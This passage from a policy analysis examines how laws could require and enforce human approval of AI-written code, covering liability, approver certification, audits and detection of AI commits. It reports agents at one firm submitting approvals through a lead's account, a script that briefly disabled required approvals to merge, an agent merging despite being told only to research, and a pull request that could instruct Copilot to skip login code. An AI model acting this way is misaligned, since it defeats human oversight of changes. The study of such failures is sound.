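A law could still name an approver, but personal penalties should depend on how much control the person had. It could punish an engineer who signed without opening the change, or who hid a known fault, and leave the company to answer for honest mistakes. It should also name the executive who decides how many changes each reviewer handles. If a company couldn't show that its approver had enough time and was free to refuse, a regulator could presume the company was at fault. Approvers might then blame their workload too readily, but a regulator could check their claims against the records companies keep of how many changes each person approves.

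### One failure and three possible payers

Suppose an AI agent's edit to a bank's login code lets people in with only a password. An engineer reads the change for ten minutes and approves it. The tests pass because they check only that legitimate customers can log in. Over a weekend, thieves with stolen passwords take $3 million. The bank's contract with the AI developer caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, which are $200,000.

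The bank would almost certainly pay first. US law requires banks to refund most unauthorized electronic withdrawals from consumers' accounts if customers report them in time, and courts generally hold employers liable for their employees' negligence at work. The bank's regulator might also fine it for weak controls.

Customers would have little reason to sue the engineer, who doesn't have $3 million. But the engineer could still suffer the most lasting harm. The engineer might lose the job and, if the law required approvers to be certified, might also lose the certificate and the ability to do similar work elsewhere.

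The bank could recover at most $200,000 from the developer, leaving it with at least 93% of the loss, and it might recover nothing. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) advises companies to allocate liability for agents that exceed their authorized boundaries, and gives changing production code as an example of an action to prohibit. If the agent had pushed its edit without permission, the bank could have claimed a clear breach. But the bank's own engineer approved the edit, so the developer could argue that the agent had stayed within its authority. Human sign-off can therefore weaken a company's claim against its AI supplier.

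| Party | Likely cost | What could increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Discipline or dismissal | Proof that the engineer never opened the change |
| Bank | $2.8 million to $3 million, plus any fine | Evidence of rushed reviews or ignored warnings |
| AI developer | Nothing to $200,000 | Evidence that it concealed a known fault, which might defeat the cap |

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It would change little here, because it covers injury, property damage and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses such as stolen deposits.

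The bank would have a better claim if a model upgrade had caused the fault and the contract had required the bank's consent to upgrades. The Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) recommends that contracts include a way to assess and approve changes to an agent after deployment. Lawmakers could go further by preventing AI developers from using a customer's approval as a complete defence. A developer can correct a recurring fault for all its customers at once, which no single bank's reviewer can do. But the bank chooses what the agent can reach and how to test its work, so making the developer pay for everything would give the bank less reason to be careful.

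### What a certificate would have to prove

A certified approver would need to recognize common security faults, judge whether the tests cover a change, and know when to refuse it and how to reverse it. Examiners could test most of this by giving candidates realistic pull requests, some with planted faults and misleading descriptions. They would also have to mark candidates down for rejecting sound changes, or someone could pass by rejecting every change.

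A general exam couldn't test whether someone knows a particular service. A certified approver might spot an insecure login and still miss the faulty aircraft maintenance rule from *The Specification as Quality Gate*, because only someone who knows when maintenance is due would see the mistake. A workable scheme would probably combine a general certificate with the employer's written confirmation that the approver knows the system. No published study appears to show that certified reviewers catch more harmful changes than uncertified ones.

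The payment-card industry offers a limited precedent. It certifies assessors to check whether companies comply with its standards. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) allows them to use AI for work such as document review, but the AI can't act as the assessor, and the human assessor remains responsible. However, assessors judge a company's controls as a whole rather than approving each code change.

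Engineering licensing offers a more demanding model for sign-off. In the United States, a licensed engineer who seals the plans for a bridge takes professional responsibility for them, and may generally seal only work done under their own supervision. A reviewer who first sees an agent's code in a finished pull request hasn't supervised the work. Under the engineering model, the approver would have to be involved from the written brief onwards, which would take far more time than a review at the end.

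The United States has tried a licensing exam for software engineers. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying first offered it in 2013 and dropped it after the April 2019 sitting. Only 81 candidates had taken it when the council announced that decision. Most software engineers can work without a licence and had no reason to sit the exam, so the low turnout doesn't show that it was bad. A law requiring certificates would create demand. But Anthropic alone would have needed 625 reviewers in September at ten minutes a review, about eight times the number who took the exam, so lawmakers would have to allow years to build the profession.

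Aviation relies more on evidence than on one person's signature. Under DO-178C, the industry standard that US regulators accept for aircraft software, a company classifies software by the worst result a failure could have. The most critical software must meet 71 objectives, and for 30 of them someone independent of the developer must verify the work. This process suits software that rarely changes. A bank that releases code several times a day couldn't produce that much evidence for each release, though it might for the part of its system that moves money.

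US aviation regulators let some manufacturers' employees approve work on the government's behalf. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress made it illegal in 2020 for supervisors to interfere with those employees' decisions. A certified software approver employed by a company would need similar protection.

Volunteers would have the most trouble meeting a certification rule. Someone who maintains a free software library in the evenings is unlikely to pay for an exam, and might give up the project if merging a change carried personal liability. Hora and Robbes found that some projects, overwhelmed by AI submissions, already limit each contributor's pull requests or have stopped accepting any. A certification rule could push more projects to do the same, including ones whose security fixes banks and hospitals depend on.

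Lawmakers could avoid most of this by placing the duty on the organization that runs the live service. A volunteer could then merge an AI-written fix under the project's own rules, and a bank's certified approver would sign before the bank installed the new version. The bank would have more work, since it may use hundreds of libraries whose code its staff have never read. But it earns money from the service, and it could use fewer libraries or pay maintainers to review the ones it needs most.

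## How such a rule could be enforced

An inspector enforcing a sign-off rule would mostly have to rely on records, since nobody can watch every approval. Manji's study of Bashi AI is probably the most detailed test so far of what an inspector can prove from such records.

### What the records at Bashi AI could prove

Manji examined all 786 pull requests that the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. For each one, he checked GitHub's records for an approval from an account other than the author's and a pass in the required tests. Both had to come before the merge and apply to the exact version merged. He also searched about 2,240 saved transcripts of his own sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for commands that approved or merged a pull request. He matched these commands to the events GitHub had recorded, checked 30 of the matches by hand, and found one mistake.

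Bashi AI tightened its approval rule in stages. Of the 391 merges before 28 September, excluding routine bot updates, 103 met both conditions. Most of the others failed because nobody had approved the change in time. From 3 October the company enforced the rule continuously on its main branch, and all 263 non-bot merges into that branch met both conditions.

However, in 71 of those 263 merges (27%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of these, the change itself also carried a marker of agent involvement. GitHub recorded all 71 as ordinary approvals by the technical lead.

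This doesn't prove that 71 human decisions were missing. Manji says he made some of the decisions himself and had an agent pass them on, and left others to agents he had told to look for faults. He kept no record of which was which, so nobody can now work out the split. The other 192 approvals came from the two engineers' accounts, but Manji had no transcripts from their computers and one of the engineers used agents to draft reviews, so nobody can tell from the records who made those decisions either.

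The study covers one small firm, Bashi AI, and the firm's technical lead conducted it. He directed the agents, managed the two engineers he surveyed, and used Claude to help with the analysis and writing. Full enforcement lasted only two weeks. But the company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit and had a strong incentive to show that its control worked, which makes an unflattering result easier to believe.

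### What an audit would find

Auditors often test a control by sampling. An older version of the payment-card standard PCI DSS, quoted in a feature proposal on GitLab, required assessors to pick some recent changes and check that the company had reviewed the code.

If an auditor had picked 25 of Bashi AI's 263 merges at random, the sample would have included about seven of the 71 on average, and the chance of missing all of them would have been about one in 4,000. But the auditor would have found nothing wrong with those seven, because each record would have shown that the technical lead had approved the right version before the merge. A larger sample wouldn't have helped, because all 263 records passed the same test.

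The auditor should have asked which people and software could use the technical lead's account. Checking how the agents logged in would have exposed the problem without any sampling.

Sampling can miss failures that are visible but rare. If two of the 263 merges had lacked an approval, a sample of 25 would have missed both about 82% of the time. Software can check every merge instead. Manji's check of all 786 needed only about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a company could run it every day. It found four merges that were wrongly recorded in the company's own log as having passed their tests. Three had failed their tests, and the fourth had not been tested before it was merged.

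The record of a genuine human approval can still overstate what the reviewer agreed to. In October an engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub counted both as full approvals, and both changes were merged through Manji's account without the fix.

### Keeping approval in human hands

One remedy is to give agents their own accounts, so that the records distinguish their actions from people's. GitLab's *Composite identity* describes a system in which an agent works through a service account linked to the person who started the task, and can do only what both the account and the person have permission to do. GitLab records that person as the resulting change's author, which stops them from approving it. But scheduled tasks run with no human user attached, so a law would have to specify who counts as the author of their changes.

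*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes another project that, like Bashi AI, started without separate accounts for agents. The agents helped turn a mathematical proof into a form a computer can check. Their first sessions used the developers' own credentials, and nothing identified the work as an agent's. The team set up separate accounts and labels later. Of the project's 2,778 commits, 788 carry an explicit sign of agent involvement, but the true number involving agents is unknown.

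Separate accounts don't stop an employee from lending their own login to an agent, so a company also needs an approval credential that only people can use. An approver might touch a physical security key, or confirm the change on a phone that no agent can control, much as Crane wanted for deletions at PocketOS. The platform must count only approvals from named people. Manji suggests a list of code owners, the people responsible for particular files, with no agents on it. This would be good evidence that a person acted, but not that they read the change, since someone who approves 240 changes a day could touch the key each time without reading any of them.

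Agents must also be unable to change the controls. On 29 September a script at Bashi AI set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request, and restored the requirement ten seconds later. An inspector who checked the settings before or afterwards would have seen nothing unusual, because GitHub's settings page shows only the current rules. Bashi AI's subscription did not include access to the audit log through GitHub's programming interface, so Manji had to reconstruct the history from transcripts and a change log that agents had helped to write.

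Written instructions worked no better at Bashi AI than at PocketOS. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. Technical mechanisms fully enforced only three of the 45 standing corrections that the team later wrote for its agents. If only people can change the settings that enforce the rule, and the platform logs each change, an inspector can see when the rule applied and who relaxed it. But a person can still relax it for a bad reason, or because an agent suggested it.

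Finally, each approval has to apply to the exact version that goes live. Between 28 September and 16 October, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals at Bashi AI because the pull requests had changed since they were approved, and reviewers approved nearly all of those pull requests again before they were merged. One engineer said that approving again took "close to zero effort" when an update hadn't altered the proposed change. A reviewer can approve the latest version without looking at the last edit, so a matching version number shows only that the approval came after that edit.

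Kainan and Hershman propose a fuller record, in which a signed file links each commit to the agent sessions that produced it and lists the models and tools used. They acknowledge that a valid signature shows only that a known signer produced the file and that nobody has altered it since, so the contents could still be false or incomplete. Their format requires the name of an accountable owner but makes the names of human reviewers optional, so a law that relied on it would need to make reviewers' names compulsory too. They haven't reported using the system in practice.

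### When the approver is Copilot

In September, GitHub introduced an option that lets an enterprise, an organization or the managers of a single codebase decide whether Copilot's approvals count. GitHub cancels Copilot's approval if someone adds new commits, as it would a person's. Every Copilot review also includes an opinion on whether the change is ready, but that opinion doesn't count by itself. The feature is still in public preview, so GitHub may change it.

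Copilot's approvals are easier to regulate than the 71 approvals at Bashi AI because they are recorded under Copilot's name. An inspector could list every merge that only Copilot approved, and the company couldn't claim that a person had approved them. The main danger is in older policies. A company that wrote "every change needs one approval" in 2024, assuming a colleague would give it, can now switch to an AI approver without changing the policy.

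An AI approver can also take instructions from the change it is reviewing. According to GitHub's guide, Copilot reads a project's review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed changes. This lets developers test new instructions before merging them, but an agent could also edit login code and, in the same pull request, tell Copilot to ignore login code. Copilot might not comply, but a company shouldn't rely on that, so administrators should leave the instruction files off the list of paths Copilot may approve.

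### Detecting code written by AI

If a rule covers only AI-written changes, companies have a reason not to label them as AI-written. An inspector would then need another way to tell whether an AI system wrote the code.

An AI agent's commits are easy to find when the agent signs them. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that a list of known agent names is enough to find signed commits, but that agents might not advertise their involvement. Users can replace Claude Code's signature with any text and can turn off Cursor's.

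Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, tested whether software could identify coding agents' commits without their signatures. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 codebases, removed the signatures from those by five agents, and trained detectors to tell them from people's commits. Given one commit of each kind, their best detectors scored the agent's commit as more likely to be an agent's about 86% of the time.

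Agents made only about 6% of the commits in the test, so 10,000 commits would include about 590 by agents. The most precise detector would flag about 880 commits, roughly 290 by agents and 590 by people, and miss the other 300 or so agent commits. Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, because Horikawa and colleagues counted a commit as human if it carried no recognized sign of AI. Even so, a regulator couldn't fairly fine anyone on this evidence.

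Horikawa and colleagues' detectors distinguished Claude Code's commits from human ones mostly by the commit message. In a typical codebase, Claude Code's median message had 73 words and the human median was 10. Without the messages, the share of pairs of Claude Code and human commits that the detectors ranked correctly fell to about 72%. When the paired commits were of similar size and from the same codebase, the detectors got at most 60% of pairs right, and guessing would get 50%. An engineer who told an agent to write short messages and make small commits would probably defeat much of the detection.

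*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) reports a more optimistic result. Its system separated AI-written from human-written pull requests with an F1 score of 0.89, where 1 would mean that it found every AI-written pull request and raised no false alarms. But the test had balanced groups, and false alarms matter much more when one group is rare. Ghaleb also found that nearly all the signal was in the descriptions and commit messages rather than the code.

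Detectors can also stop working as agents change. Horikawa and colleagues found that the share of pairs in which a detector recognized Copilot's commits fell from 83% to 61% within ten months, then recovered. Djire (2026), in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, found that two specialized detectors labelled almost everything as AI-written, including code by people. This is weaker evidence of ageing, because the test used only 18 programming problems, and most of the AI tools that solved them date from about the same period as the detectors. *AICD Bench* (2026) criticizes the field for testing detectors in controlled conditions that leave out unfamiliar models and code written to avoid detection.

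Regulators might face disputes over whether AI wrote a change, like one that Horikawa and colleagues describe in an open-source media player project. A contributor submitted a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said that AI had only completed lines as they typed. No one can tell from the public record who was right.

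### Covering every change to critical systems

Lawmakers could avoid the question of whether an AI wrote a change by requiring a person to approve every change to certain critical systems. Some organizations already have a rule like this. Miami University's *Best Practice* requires someone other than the author to approve every merge in one group of its IT projects.

A rule that is stricter for AI changes than for human ones gives engineers a reason to hide their use of agents. In GitLab's *Require additional approvals for merge requests with AI-authored commits*, a customer asks for a setting that would require two human approvals for commits from AI accounts and one for commits from people. An engineer could avoid the second approval by letting an agent commit under the engineer's own name. A rule that treats all changes alike removes this incentive.

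A rule that covers every change requires people to approve even those that no AI touched. Compared with a rule for AI-written changes alone, it increases the number of approvals by a third at a company where AI writes 75% of changes, and makes the number five times as high where AI writes 20%. The increase is therefore smallest at the companies that use AI most. At other companies, applying the rule only to a list of critical systems keeps the total down.

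An inspector would still need to know that a person approved the change and that the same person hadn't told an agent to make it. The company would have to log who started each task, even if it didn't have to prove who wrote each line.

### Five ways to enforce the rule

A government could write the rule into the licences of regulated industries or into its own purchasing contracts. It could ask platforms such as GitHub to build the rule into their default settings. It could also require regular audits, or wait for an incident and then punish companies that ignored the rule.

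| Route | Bank | Small company | Open-source project | Foreign supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed sectors | Strong, since supervisors already inspect it | No effect unless it supplies a licensed firm | No direct effect | Works through its customers' contracts |
| Government purchasing | Matters only if it sells to the government | Strong if it sells to the government | No direct effect | Strong while it wants the contract |
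| Platform defaults | Weak, since it sets its own rules | Useful but easy to switch off | Useful but easy to switch off | Works only if it uses the platform |
| Audits | Strong | Expensive | Nobody to pay for them | Depends on access to its records |
| Penalties after incidents | Strong | Limited by what it can pay | Hard to justify against volunteers | Hard to collect |

Licensed sectors are the easiest place to start. A bank's supervisor can demand records and restrict the bank's business if those records are poor. It also has indirect power over foreign suppliers, because DORA already requires EU banks to include inspection and audit rights in contracts for technology that supports critical functions. An open-source project would have no obligations to the supervisor, and the bank would sign off when it installed a new version. But a rule limited to banks, hospitals and power companies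 would not have covered PocketOS, which served car-rental businesses.

Purchasing rules apply to any company that wants government contracts, wherever it is based. FedRAMP's deadlines for cloud providers to fix security flaws are a recent example. In the United States, a contractor that knowingly lies about compliance to get paid can owe three times the government's loss, so a false promise of human approval would be risky. A small company might decide that the paperwork costs more than the contract is worth. The rules also wouldn't apply to a company that sells nothing to the government.

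Platform defaults would reach small companies and open-source projects fastest, and open-source projects seem to need them. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* examined pull requests from June and July 2025 in popular public projects. Even among outside contributors without permission to change the code directly, the odds of human review were 63.7% lower when an agent wrote the pull request. Of the agents' merged pull requests that changed both application code and deployment files, 43% to 56% were merged without outside review, half of them in under about 31 minutes. Agents and projects have changed since then, so today's figures could be quite different.

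A default setting holds only as long as the platform and its customers want it to. On 20 July, GitHub began automatically requesting Copilot reviews in codebases where customers had turned on its Code Quality service. According to GitHub (2026), customers objected, and the company had reversed the change by 7 August. That was a reasonable response to complaints, but GitHub could drop a human-approval default just as quickly.

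Platforms also sell exceptions to approval rules. GitLab's *Service Account & Access Token Exceptions for Merge Request Approval Policies* describes a feature that lets chosen automated accounts bypass the rules and push straight to protected branches. It is meant for routine automation and emergencies, and it keeps an audit record. But AI agents can use service accounts too, so an exception made for a harmless update script could also let an AI agent bypass approval. A law could require platforms to offer a human-only approval setting and to give every customer, including those on cheap plans, a full history of their rules and exceptions. Large developers that build their own systems, as Anthropic has, would need a separate duty.

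Audits suit organizations that can pay for them. A bank's auditors could use software to check every merge for human approval, test whether an agent can use an approver's account, and ask a few reviewers to explain changes they had signed. The interviews matter because approval records don't show how much of a change the reviewer read. A three-person company could run the software check itself but might struggle to pay for the rest. A foreign supplier could send an auditor's report, though its customers would have to trust that the auditor had done more than check the approval records.

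Penalties after an incident cost little until something goes wrong, but the evidence may be gone by then. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so Manji had none from before 14 September. An investigator who arrived two months after a failure would have found a normal approval from the technical lead and no transcript showing that an agent had submitted that approval. The law would need to require companies to keep agents' logs for at least a year or so. It could also treat a change as unapproved unless the company can show that a person approved it.

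The size of the penalty is another problem. The daily fines in the AI Kill Switch Act are meant for companies with at least $500 million in revenue from an AI system, and a fraction of one day's fine could close a small business. A volunteer who maintains a free software library earns no revenue from it. A foreign supplier with no assets in the country could ignore a fine, but the regulator could order the banks it supervises to stop using that supplier's software.
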